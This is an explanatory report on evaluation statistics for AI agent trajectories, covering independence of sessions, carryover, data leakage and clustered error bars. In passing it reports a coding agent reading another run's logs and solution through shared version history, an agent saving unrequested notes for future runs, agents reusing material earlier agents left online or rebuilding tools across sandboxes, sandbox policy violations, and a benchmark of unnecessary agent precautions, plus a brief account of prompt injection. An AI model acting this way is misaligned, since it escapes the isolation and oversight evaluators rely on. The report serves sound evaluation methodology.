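# Independent sessions, separate data sets and duplicate files in evaluations of AI agent trajectories

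## Sessions, episodes and the three data sets

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by running commands, opening files, filling in web forms or calling other software, then reading the results and choosing its next action. Developers log this activity and use the logs to estimate how often an agent succeeds or breaks a rule, and to build programs that flag failures and attacks. Both uses depend on counts, which are reliable only if the sessions behind the logs are independent of one another, the data used to develop a detection program do not overlap with the data used to test it, and no log is counted twice.

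### From steps to sessions

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a billing page that shows the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. Here is an invented log of the attempt.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for "discount" | Three files contain the word |
| 2 | Open the file that computes totals | 80 lines; line 41 subtracts the discount after adding tax |
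| 3 | Rewrite line 41 so that the discount comes first | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | 23 of 24 pass; one total is off by a cent |
| 5 | Change the rounding rule on line 44 | File saved |

After step 5 the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, and stops. (It never ran the tests again.)

Each row is one *step*: an action by the agent together with the observation it gets back. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from its start to the point where the agent stops or someone stops it. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of steps of one episode, so the table shows a single trajectory. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a collection of synthetic trajectories for testing attack detectors, write a trajectory as

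T = (u, W, (r₁, a₁, x₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, xₙ, oₙ)).

Here u is the user's instruction and W is the world in which the agent operates, including the user's identity and contacts. Each inner bracket is a step, which consists of a thought r, a tool a, the arguments x that the agent passes to the tool, and the observation o that the tool returns. In step 2 of the billing log, the tool is a file reader, the argument is the file's name, and the observation is the file's text. The table leaves out the thoughts.

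The trajectory alone may not show whether an episode succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. For the billing page, someone has to run the tests to find the outcome. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) considers an agent that requests a change to a service and stops before the service has applied it, so an immediate score can differ from a later one. From here on, we assume that a reliable check has labelled every episode a success or a failure.

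Each start of the agent begins a new *session*, with its own context (the text the model can see), memory and environment state (the files, databases and accounts the agent can change). Evaluators who want independent attempts start a new session for each one. In *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production tasks, the three repetitions of each combination of benchmark, agent program and model run in three fresh sandboxes that share no state. A session can also cover several tasks. The agent that worked on the billing page may take the next four tickets from the same queue, in the same copy of the code, with its notes from the first ticket still in its context. That session then contains five episodes and produces five trajectories.

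Terms vary across the literature. Anthropic calls an attempt a trial and its record a transcript, a trace or a trajectory. Poolside, which makes coding agents, uses "trajectory" for a record of how an agent ran from start to finish, and its trajectory viewer also lists previous turns. Many papers speak of a "run", which may be an episode or a session, so readers need to check what a paper means by "400 runs".

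### Estimating a rate

The simplest use of trajectories is to estimate a rate, such as the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds or the share in which it violates a company policy. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, calls such a figure "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from six agent systems and found that success rates from single runs of the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling the competing agents apart on one coding task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

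The usual measure of this noise is the *standard error*: roughly, how far the estimate would typically fall from the true rate if one repeated the whole exercise with fresh data. For a rate the derivation is short. Score each success 1 and each failure 0. If the true rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has that variance divided by n, and the standard error is the square root:

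SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true success rate p is unknown, so the standard error is estimated from the observed rate. With 80% success and n = 100, it is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score and calculates a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 72.2% to 87.8%. Quadrupling n would halve the width of the interval.

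According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, a draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) go further and argue for explicit statistical models of evaluation results.

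The derivation assumes that any two outcomes are *independent*, meaning that learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials. The probability that it passes three independent trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. If the three trials instead share a server whose state decides all three outcomes, the agent still succeeds in 75% of trials, but it also passes all three 75% of the time. Dependence also affects the standard error. When outcomes rise and fall together, the variance of their average contains an extra term for each pair of outcomes, which the formula sets to zero. The true error is therefore larger than the formula gives, by an amount that statisticians express as the design effect.

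Exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, matters for detectors. Observations are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, if someone draws all five balls without replacement from an urn holding four white balls and one black ball, the black ball is equally likely to turn up in any position, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because once the black ball is out, the rest must be white.

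If a good or bad start affects all five episodes of a session alike, the episodes are dependent but may still be exchangeable, like draws from the urn. If the agent learns from its early tickets, the episodes are not exchangeable, because episode 5 is more likely to succeed than episode 1.

The analyst still has to decide what n should count. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the analyst treats as one observation when computing a rate or its uncertainty. Each step in a trajectory builds on what the agent did before, so errors at different steps are correlated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In the billing log, the edit at step 5 responds to a test result that depends on the edit at step 3. Analysts may still be tempted to count steps because there are so many of them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain have 71,024 steps in 12,536 trajectories,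 or nearly six per trajectory.

Whole attempts present the same difficulty as steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks with three repeats each. This gives fifteen scores per agent configuration, but the analysis combines the repeats into one score per task, leaving five paired observations. Casheekar and Tangirala make the general point that having its own identifier does not make a run a separate trial.

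The choice of n also affects whether the 95% interval is reliable. Its factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. An analyst with 300 episodes from 60 sessions may have enough data if each episode counts as a data point, but not if each session does.

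### Building a detector

A *detector* is a program that reads a trajectory and outputs a score, such as the risk that the episode failed or that an attacker hijacked it. Attackers usually hijack an agent through its observations, by planting an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads and obeys. As a baseline, Pinjari and Saint-Germain fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to surface features of their trajectories. It caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker from the injection to the end of the episode, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent did so for a step or two and then returned to its task. Its false alarm rate was nearly twice as high on attacks that the agent had resisted as on harmless episodes. Since a single model generated all the trajectories, these percentages may not carry over to real logs, but they show why a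 detector needs testing on more than the easy cases.

Developers need data for four purposes. The detector learns its internal parameters from the *training set*. Developers use the *validation set* to choose among models, features and settings. They use the *calibration set* only to turn a finished detector's scores into a threshold or a probability, and the *test set* only to estimate how well the final system performs.

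Suppose a team has trained two detectors for the billing agent, one that looks at test results in the log and one that reads every step. The team compares them on the validation set and keeps the better one, which gives scores from 0 to 1. It uses the calibration set to choose the score that should trigger an alarm, say 0.7. It then uses the test set to measure how many failures the detector catches at that threshold and how many successes it wrongly flags. Developers hold all three sets back from training, and their boundaries cause most of the difficulties discussed below.

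### Four hundred input paths

This report uses one example throughout. A team passes 400 input paths to its evaluation program. An *input path* is the file address from which the program reads a trajectory. The paths lead to only 300 distinct trajectories, because 200 appear once in the list and 100 appear twice. The 300 trajectories come from 60 sessions of 5 episodes each.

The agent succeeds in 240 of its 300 episodes (80%). For simplicity, we assume that the doubled trajectories have the same success rate as the rest, so the program also reports 80% (320 of 400).

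Ordinary use can duplicate a trajectory. Poolside saves trajectory files on the user's machine when the user works from the command line, and its web console also offers trajectories for download as JSON. A user who saves a session both ways and later runs an evaluation program on the whole folder can end up with the same record under two names.

The team wants to publish the success rate with an error bar. It also wants a failure detector that raises false alarms on at most 5% of successful episodes, which would be 12 of the 240. The remaining 60 episodes are failures. (That there are also 60 sessions is a coincidence.)

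To compute the error bar, the team has to determine how many observations it has. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points if n = 400 and 5.2 if n = 60.

To build the detector, the team has to divide its trajectories among the training, validation, calibration and test sets, and decide which trajectories must stay in the same set. That decision affects the guarantee on false alarms, because conformal prediction, a standard method for setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, requires calibration data that are exchangeable with the new cases.

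Before doing either, the team has to find out which files in its folder are copies. It cannot rely on file paths or similarity alone, because two paths can lead to the same trajectory and two nearly identical files can record different episodes.

### The history of the concern

Ecologists have argued about the first of these problems for more than forty years. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates 1 metre and 10 metres down in a lake. The researcher fills sixteen net bags with leaves and, to save effort, sinks eight of them at a single spot at each depth. A month later, the researcher finds a statistically significant difference in decomposition. This result supports only a difference between the two spots, because two spots at the same depth might have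 differed just as much.

Reading the result as a finding about depth is pseudoreplication, Hurlbert's term for testing for a treatment effect with data in which the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not statistically independent. The locations are the units of the study, and the bags are more like measuring instruments. The same error can occur in agent evaluation, where sessions correspond to locations and episodes to bags.

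Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found this error in 27% of them, or in 48% of those that applied inferential statistics. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) gives the size of that second group as 101 studies. These rates describe field ecology between 1960 and 1980, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in papers about AI agents.

In *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank disputes the diagnosis. He argues that concerns about dependent samples, and about samples that do not match the scope of the hypothesis, come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. On scope, Hurlbert does allow the significance test on eight bags from one spot, provided the researcher claims only that two spots differ. By the same reasoning, five episodes from one session are good evidence about that session, but they are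 not five separate pieces of evidence about the agent in general.

The corresponding worry for detectors is *leakage*, in which information from data meant to be held out influences how a system is fitted, chosen or calibrated. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers from 17 fields that had documented errors in research using machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. The eight types of leakage they distinguish include duplicates, which can put the same data in both the training set and the test set, and test samples that depend on training samples. For example, a study of tissue images had used different images of the same patient in the two sets.

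Leakage can reverse a study's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil war far better than older statistical models. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression. Their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list draws on reviews that set out to find errors, so its total is a lower bound and does not show what share of all scientific papers is affected.

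Kapoor and Narayanan write that dependence between training and test samples does not count as leakage if the scientific claim is about a distribution with the same dependence structure. For example, a hospital that wants predictions only for patients already in its training data may test on those patients. A team that planned to use its failure detector only on further episodes from the same 60 sessions could rely on this exception, but most teams want a detector for future sessions.

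## When one session is independent of another

The billing team can treat its 60 sessions as 60 separate observations only if no session changed the conditions or result of another. Separate identifiers do not guarantee this, because session 12 would have its own identifier even if it had worked on a database that session 11 left half repaired.

*Carryover* is an effect of one session on the starting conditions or outcome of another. Casheekar and Tangirala define *cross-unit separation* as the condition that one run cannot change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome, which rules out carryover. (Each of their runs corresponds to a session with a single episode.) A temporary file from session 11 is irrelevant if nothing in session 12 reads it, but a saved password may matter a great deal. The condition applies only within a boundary that the evaluator declares in advance,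 because nobody can trace every consequence of what an agent does on the open internet.

Statisticians have long studied the same problem, which they call interference. In a vaccine trial, for example, vaccinating one member of a household may protect the others, so an unvaccinated person's health may depend on who else got the vaccine.

### Separation and finality

A second condition, *outcome finality*, is easy to confuse with separation. It holds when the available evidence determines the outcome that the evaluation claims to measure, so that later events cannot change it. Either condition can fail to hold when the agent stops.

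Suppose in session A the billing agent corrects the page and asks a deployment service to publish it. The service replies that it has accepted the request, the agent stops, and the new page appears two minutes later. If the team checks the page right away, it records a failure for an attempt that is about to succeed. Meanwhile, session B has started on the same test server, and the page changes halfway through its work.

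The team can fix either problem and still have the other. If it waits two minutes before scoring, A's result is final, but B still finds A's page on the server. B won't find A's page if the team gives it a separate server, but A's early score is still wrong. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore do not accept a general assurance that someone cleaned up the environment. The evaluator has to state which resources the cleanup restored, how anyone checked, and which of the two conditions the evidence supports.

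When an outcome is final also depends on how the evaluator words it. An evaluator can judge "The page is correct when the agent stops" as soon as the agent stops, but may have to wait up to 24 hours to judge "The page is correct within 24 hours". To check a claim that the agent's request eventually succeeds, someone must follow the request until the service reports that it has finished, failed or cancelled the job. If nobody does, the correct label is "unresolved".

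Some evaluations meet both conditions by design. A simulator can finish every tool call before it returns an answer, and restore all its state before the next session begins. The conditions can fail when a service works in the background or persists after the session ends.

### A replay with the agents' actions held fixed

To see how much depends on these arrangements, Casheekar and Tangirala ran an experiment without a language model. They took tasks and tools from AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents, and wrote a program that replays a fixed list of tool calls. One call sends a local web service a request to write a value. The service acknowledges the request immediately and writes the value after a set delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds.

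In each pair of replays, run A requests the write. Run B then starts with fresh task files and sets the service to its own starting value. B succeeds if the service still holds that value at scoring time and fails if A's write has replaced it. Five schedule identifiers, four delays and ten repetitions give 200 pairs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Pairs in which A changed B |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
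| Each run stores its values under its own key (separate namespaces) | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset between A and B | 0 of 200 |
| A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

The last two rows are controls. They confirm that the change in B comes from A's write and from nothing else in the setup.

Three of the four delays in the schedule are longer than zero, and A changed B in all 150 pairs with such a delay. A schedule with more zero delays would therefore have produced a figure lower than 75%.

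In the 50 unharmed pairs, there was no delay, so A's write arrived before B began and B's start-up routine overwrote it. With a delay of even 25 milliseconds, B set its starting value first and A's write then replaced it. The start-up routine therefore acted as a reset, but it failed whenever a write from A was still on its way. The verified reset waits until A's write can no longer take effect, then restores B's starting value and checks it before B begins. A team that wipes its test server between sessions but does not check for unfinished jobs is using the weaker kind of reset.

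In the same setup, the success rate depended on when the evaluator scored the write. Scoring at the moment the run ended gave 50 successes in 200 runs, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200. Under a third policy, the evaluator cancelled any pending write, confirmed the cancellation and then scored, which again gave 50 successes. The first and third policies produce the same tally, but the 150 failures are final only under the third. Under the first, they would have become successes a fraction of a second later.

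The replay by Casheekar and Tangirala is useful for its comparison of remedies. It also shows that the agents' actions are identical in the contaminated and clean pairs, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading what the agents did. The carryover itself may seem trivial, since anyone who builds a shared service with delayed writes should expect the writes to land on the wrong run. The replay is no evidence of how often carryover happens, and Casheekar and Tangirala do not offer it as such. They imposed the delays and the shared state, and the repetitions only confirm that the timing was stable.

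### What benchmarks document

If the actions do not reveal carryover, readers must rely on what evaluators write about their methods. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public papers and documentation of ten agent benchmarks and evaluation frameworks, as they stood on 15 August 2026. They checked whether each one's sources explain how state is reset or deliberately kept, what happens to unfinished work, and why the runs may count separately.

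| Question | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment of unfinished work | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Eight benchmarks have explicit evidence of a reset, but only three have explicit evidence of separate runs, because a reset may not cover everything a run can change. The three are SWE-bench (repairs to real software), τ-bench (customer service) and AgentCanary (agent security). OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, explicitly returns its virtual machine to a saved state before each task. But its sources do not document what happens to services outside the machine, so its evidence for separate runs is only partial. Cybench, a set of security exercises, has the same gap. Its containers start clean, but its sources do not offer similar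 evidence for anything outside them.

In RE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning research, an agent can start long computations in the background. The sources do not explain what happens to those still running when time is up. τ-bench and ToolSandbox do not leave work running in this way, because their tools are ordinary functions that complete each change before returning.

These counts come from a purposive sample of ten benchmarks. Five had appeared in an earlier audit, and the review added the other five because their descriptions mention persistent services, long computations or system monitoring, where boundary problems are to be expected. One person assigned all the codes, and nobody repeated the coding. Most importantly, "partial" describes a benchmark's documentation, and a benchmark with that code may still isolate its runs perfectly. The review gives readers reason to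 ask for more evidence about seven of the benchmarks, but not to conclude that the runs affected one another.

### How carryover happens in practice

In the replay, the researchers built the connection between runs, but agents in real evaluations sometimes find one that the evaluators did not know about.

Version control can connect one session to another. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were asked to write a program that recognises Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. Each agent had three runs per study, and in each run it repeatedly changed its code, measured the score and kept the changes that helped. One Codex run started in a git worktree, a working folder that shares its database of past versions with other folders of the same project. The agent used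 that database to read the logs of earlier runs and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Its instructions had not forbidden this.

The team discarded the affected runs, repeated them, and gave every later run a new copy of the project with no shared history. It could not do the same for its first study, in which all six runs shared one database. In that study every Codex run beat every Claude run, partly because each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 memorised verse numbers and the Claude programs contained none. Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that a later run could have read an earlier one, but argue that copying would not create the difference they found, because an agent that copied from a solution without memorised answers would also lack them.

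That is a good reply to the worry that Codex copied from Claude. It does not deal with a Codex run that read an earlier Codex run, which could have picked up the memorised numbers, or the idea of using them. Three runs with the same habit might then be one discovery and two copies. The same worry affects the significance test. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, so if the agents did not differ, the three Codex runs would take the top three places with probability 1/20. This is where the study's p-value of 0.05 comes from, and the calculation takes all six runs to be separate. (The team itself puts little weight on the test and relies on the programs.)

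Agents' memory can also link sessions, because many agents can save notes that persist after a session ends. Twice in the same project, Claude saved unrequested advice for "future runs on this repo". The notes had no effect, but only because the experimenters never reused a folder path. Askarbekuly and colleagues now recommend that evaluators check persistent memory, global settings and account-level context after every run.

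Agents with internet access can also leave things online, and starting a fresh container for each session doesn't remove them. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which agents found and used what an earlier agent had left in public. Casheekar and Tangirala also cite accounts by OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face of an agent that used public services and rebuilt its tools across short-lived sandboxes. These incidents show that such carryover happens, but not how often.

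### When one agent inherits another's work

Some evaluations deliberately pass files from one session to the next. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 pairs of sessions this way in *AGENT-RISK*, a framework for estimating the risk of changes to deployed agents. In each pair, an agent worked on a task for up to 7 steps by typing commands into a sandboxed computer. A second copy of the agent, with an empty context, then continued in the same workspace for up to 8 steps. A fixed program checked whether each copy had violated the sandbox's policy.

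The first agent violated the policy in 16.9% of relays and the second in 11.5%. If the two events were independent, both would occur in about 1.95% of relays, the product of the two rates. Both agents actually violated the policy in 136 relays, or 8.5%.

The difference between 8.5% and 1.95% mixes the effect of the shared task with any carryover from the first agent to the second. Both agents in a relay work on the same task, and some tasks make violations more likely for any agent. Zhao and colleagues sorted the tasks into risk classes and calculated that, given each agent's violation rate within each class, both agents must violate the policy in at least 3.1% of relays, so the shared task alone rules out the 1.95% figure.

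A cleaner test is to compare the second agent's own violation rates under different starting conditions. It violated the policy in 17.8% of runs when it started the same tasks in a clean workspace, compared with 11.5% in the relay, a difference of 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.8). When it started from a saved copy of the workspace that the first agent had left, the rate was just under 12%, close to the relay. So there was carryover, and it made violations by the second agent less common. Perhaps the first agent had often done the risky part of the task already, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

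The relay shows why carryover should not be inferred from correlation. The inherited workspace reduced the next agent's bad behaviour on average, although someone looking only at the joint rate would conclude that one agent's bad behaviour encourages the next agent's. Measuring one session's effect on another requires comparing runs with the first session's influence to runs without it.

### Closing the routes

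Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend isolating runs "by construction, not instruction". Telling an agent not to look at other sessions works only if the agent obeys, and obedience may be one of the things being tested.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unnecessary precautions by coding agents, is an example of isolation by construction. Each of its 9,600 episodes began in a fresh container with its own configuration directory, so conversations, cached text and changed files could not pass from one episode to the next. The agents had no access to the products of other runs and could use the network only to reach the service that supplied the model. This setup prevents information from passing between episodes through files, version history, local memory or public websites. Information could still pass through the model provider's service, so account-level context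 belongs on the list of things to check.

Not every evaluation can go that far. An agent that researches a question online needs the internet, and one that operates a company's booking system may need the real system. Namespaces can then keep each session's data separate within a shared service, provided that passwords and other resources are separate too. A verified reset can also work when sessions run one after another, but not when they run at the same time, because a reset for one session would disturb the others.

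The evaluator also needs a record of what is still going on when a session ends, which the trajectory may not show. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an *open-effects record*, with an entry for each operation or resource that might outlast the session. Each entry lists the action that started it, the system that controls it, how to look it up, its current status and the other sessions that could encounter it. For the delayed write in their replay, the entry would show a pending request and a storage key that B can read. The evaluator would then know to wait, cancel the request or give B another key.

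The replay does not test whether such records help in real evaluations, and the records can only be as complete as the monitoring behind them. An empty record may mean that nothing was left open or that nobody noticed an open connection. Evaluators can check for unknown routes by planting a marker in one session and looking for it in others. If they cannot close a connection, they have to represent it in the analysis or count the connected sessions as one group.

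### Why pass^k needs separate attempts

Carryover is especially damaging to measures of reliability such as *pass^k*, which τ-bench defines as the probability that k independent and identically distributed attempts at a task all succeed. The agent in Anthropic's example succeeds in 75% of its trials, so its pass^3 is the 42% given earlier.

Now suppose that the billing agent attempts the same repair in session after session, and that the sessions share one copy of the code. After a success, the next session inherits a tidy project and succeeds with probability 0.95. After a failure it inherits a mess and succeeds with probability 0.15. If the first session succeeds with probability 0.75, so does the second, because

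0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75,

and the same holds for every later session. The overall success rate is thus still 75%. But the probability of three successes in a row is now 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 68%.

Carryover can also make a success less likely after another success. If each success uses up a test discount code that the next session could have used, the probability of success might be 0.70 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. The overall rate is again 75%, but the probability of three successes in a row falls to 37%. The model is the same in all these cases, and only the state that the evaluator allowed to pass from one session to the next differs. A customer with a different setup should therefore not expect the published figure.

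The usual way to estimate pass^k hides the problem. Given n attempts with c successes, evaluators calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 attempts, 6 successes and k = 3, this is 20/56, or 36%. The order of the attempts does not enter the formula. That is as it should be for separate attempts under the same conditions, which are exchangeable. But suppose the two failures came first, and the third session then left a note that helped all the later ones succeed. Someone who starts without the note should expect worse than 36%, and someone who has it should expect much better.

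Casheekar and Tangirala point out that one can still compute the formula when attempts affect one another, but the result is no longer the probability that k independent attempts all succeed. τ-bench restores its database between runs, which makes its attempts less likely to affect one another.

### When memory is the thing measured

Some evaluations need sessions that share memory. If an assistant remembers its user's preferences and past requests, someone who wants to know how well it works after a month of use cannot wipe its memory between sessions, since that would remove what they are studying.

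Casheekar and Tangirala treat the continuing stream as the unit of analysis in such a case. If the assistant holds 40 conversations over the month, the evaluator has one observation of a month's use, not 40 observations of a conversation. To get 20 observations, the evaluator can start 20 copies of the assistant from the same initial state, with separate memories, and follow each for a month. The copies must then stay separate from each other, but carryover within each copy is part of what the evaluation measures. AgentCanary similarly keeps state across the sessions of a declared multi-session task and uses temporary containers to keep that state away from other tasks.

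The same is true of the relays. If a company's agents take over one another's workspaces, the 17.8% figure from clean starts is sound, but it measures a situation that the company's customers will not encounter. The relevant unit is the relay, and each of the 1,600 relays needs to be separate from the others.

### Common causes

Sessions can also have correlated results even though none of them affects another. Suppose the model provider has a fault between two and three in the afternoon, and all nine sessions that the billing team runs in that hour fail. The outcomes are not statistically independent, yet separation holds. Casheekar and Tangirala say explicitly that separation does not require every source of correlation between runs to disappear.

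One can tell a common cause from carryover by asking whether session B would have gone differently if session A had never run. If the team had cancelled the first session of the afternoon, the other eight would still have failed, which points to a common cause. The replay's control without a write tests this experimentally. A shared operating system can produce either kind of dependence. A bug that breaks the same command in every session is a common cause, but if session A fills the disk and session B then can't save its work, that is carryover.

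Better isolation would not have helped, because even nine perfectly sealed containers would all have failed during the provider's fault. The team could instead spread its sessions over several days, or record when each one ran and account for the fault in the analysis. The simple standard error formula requires sessions to be independent, and separating them is only part of that.

Sessions that share a model server are harder to classify. To save time, a server often processes requests from several sessions in one batch. Zhao and colleagues note that, with standard numerical routines, the output for a request can depend on what else is in the batch. The differences start out tiny, but one changed word can lead an agent to take different actions. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes with the same model and settings, and all 99 came out the same. When they changed only the numerical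 routines, 2 of the 99 did.

Strictly speaking, session A affects session B whenever the two share a batch. But A presumably changes only which random outcome B gets, not B's chance of success. If so, the team loses little by counting both sessions. An evaluator who needs to repeat a session exactly can use routines whose output does not depend on the batch, as Zhao and colleagues did for the relays.

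Sessions are most often dependent because they share a task. Luo and colleagues isolated all 9,600 of their episodes, but the episodes came from 200 pairs of nearly identical tasks. Eight agent configurations attempted each task in a pair three times. A task that leads an agent to take needless precautions once is likely to do so again, even in a clean container. They therefore treat the 200 task pairs as their independent sampling units.

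## How much evidence one session gives

Keeping sessions apart doesn't make the episodes within each one less alike. Even if the billing team's 60 sessions never affected one another, its 300 episodes may provide much less evidence than 300 independent observations.

### Why episodes of one session resemble each other

A language model generates each token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the text before it, so a chance difference early on can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two attempts by the same agent to repair Django, a web framework, at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens of the agent's reasoning were identical. Then the agent planned to search for a particular class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second,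 it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Trajectories in the paper's experiments typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

One problem can affect several episodes of the same session. Suppose a billing agent handles five tickets in a session and wrongly decides during the first that the database stores prices in dollars rather than cents. That mistake stays in the agent's context for the other four tickets. A problem in the environment can also affect every ticket. If the session starts with an expired password, the agent will probably fail all five.

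Some log formats multiply the rows further. *Adopting the Trajectory Level Aggregation for Faster Training* (2025), a guide to the agent-training framework Agent Lightning, describes two ways of storing an interaction. The default, transition-level aggregation, stores an interaction of N turns as N training samples, each of which repeats the history up to that turn. Trajectory-level aggregation stores the whole interaction as one sample.

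In training, the default mainly wastes computation and memory, but it causes a worse problem for anyone who counts the rows. Suppose the billing team exports its episodes this way, and successful episodes take 5 turns while failed ones take 10. The 240 successes become 1,200 rows and the 60 failures become 600. The success rate per row is 67% instead of 80%, and the simple formula gives it a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points.

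### The design effect

Going back to one row per episode corrects the rate, but the error bar still has to account for how much episodes in the same session resemble each other. The usual measure of this is the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between sessions. When outcomes are successes and failures, ρ is also the probability that an episode succeeds given that another episode in its session succeeded, minus the probability that it succeeds given that the other one failed. With an 80% success rate and ρ = 0.5, these probabilities are 90% and 40%.

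Suppose each session has m episodes, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes from the same session have correlation ρ. The total for a session then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms:

Var(session total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The sessions are independent, so their variances add up. With n episodes in n/m sessions, the grand total has variance nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

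Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent episodes that would be equally precise:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For the billing team, n = 300, m = 5 and the success rate is 80%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
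| 0 | 1 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 5.2 |

If the within-session correlation ρ is 0, episodes from the same session are no more alike than episodes from different sessions, and all 300 count as independent evidence. If ρ is 1, every session is all successes or all failures, so the second to fifth episodes add no information. At ρ = 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%, compared with 75.5% to 84.5% under the simple formula, which assumes independent episodes.

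Longer sessions are a poor way to get more evidence. If the team doubled every session to ten episodes, it would have 600 episodes, but at ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size would rise only from 100 to 109. No session length could raise it above 120. Adding ten new sessions of five episodes instead would raise it to 117 with only 50 more episodes.

The derivation assumes that all pairs of episodes in a session are equally correlated. If neighbouring episodes are more alike than distant ones, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs.

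### One episode per session

A simple way to avoid the problem is to keep only one episode from each session. The team then has 60 independent observations and a standard error of 5.2 points, whatever ρ is. This is safe, but it reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 60 at ρ = 0.5, and at ρ = 0 it discards four fifths of the evidence for no benefit.

The team must also choose the episode without looking at its outcome. Always keeping the first one meets this condition, but the rate then measures how the agent performs from a fresh start. Customers who leave the agent to work through a queue may see a different rate.

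The rule makes more sense before the team collects data. If sessions are easy to start, the team can run 300 sessions of one episode each and get a standard error of 2.3 points. If it already has 60 sessions of five episodes each, it should usually keep every episode and analyse the data by session.

### Analysing the data by session

The most common method uses *clustered standard errors*. Suppose the successes are distributed as follows. The mean is four successes per session, so the third column compares each session with four.

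| Successes out of 5 | Sessions | Difference from 4 | Squared differences, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | +1 | 32 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 16 |
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 96 |

The squared differences add up to 144. The square root is 12, and dividing by the 300 episodes gives 0.04, or 4.0 percentage points. (Statistical software often makes a small upward correction for the number of sessions.)

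The important step is to add up the outcomes within each session before squaring, so that five failures in one session count as one large deviation. A calculation by episode would treat them as five small, unrelated deviations. The team doesn't need to know ρ or assume that all pairs of episodes are equally correlated. It can calculate ρ from the result, because the variance is three times what the simple formula gives, so 1 + 4ρ = 3 and ρ = 0.5.

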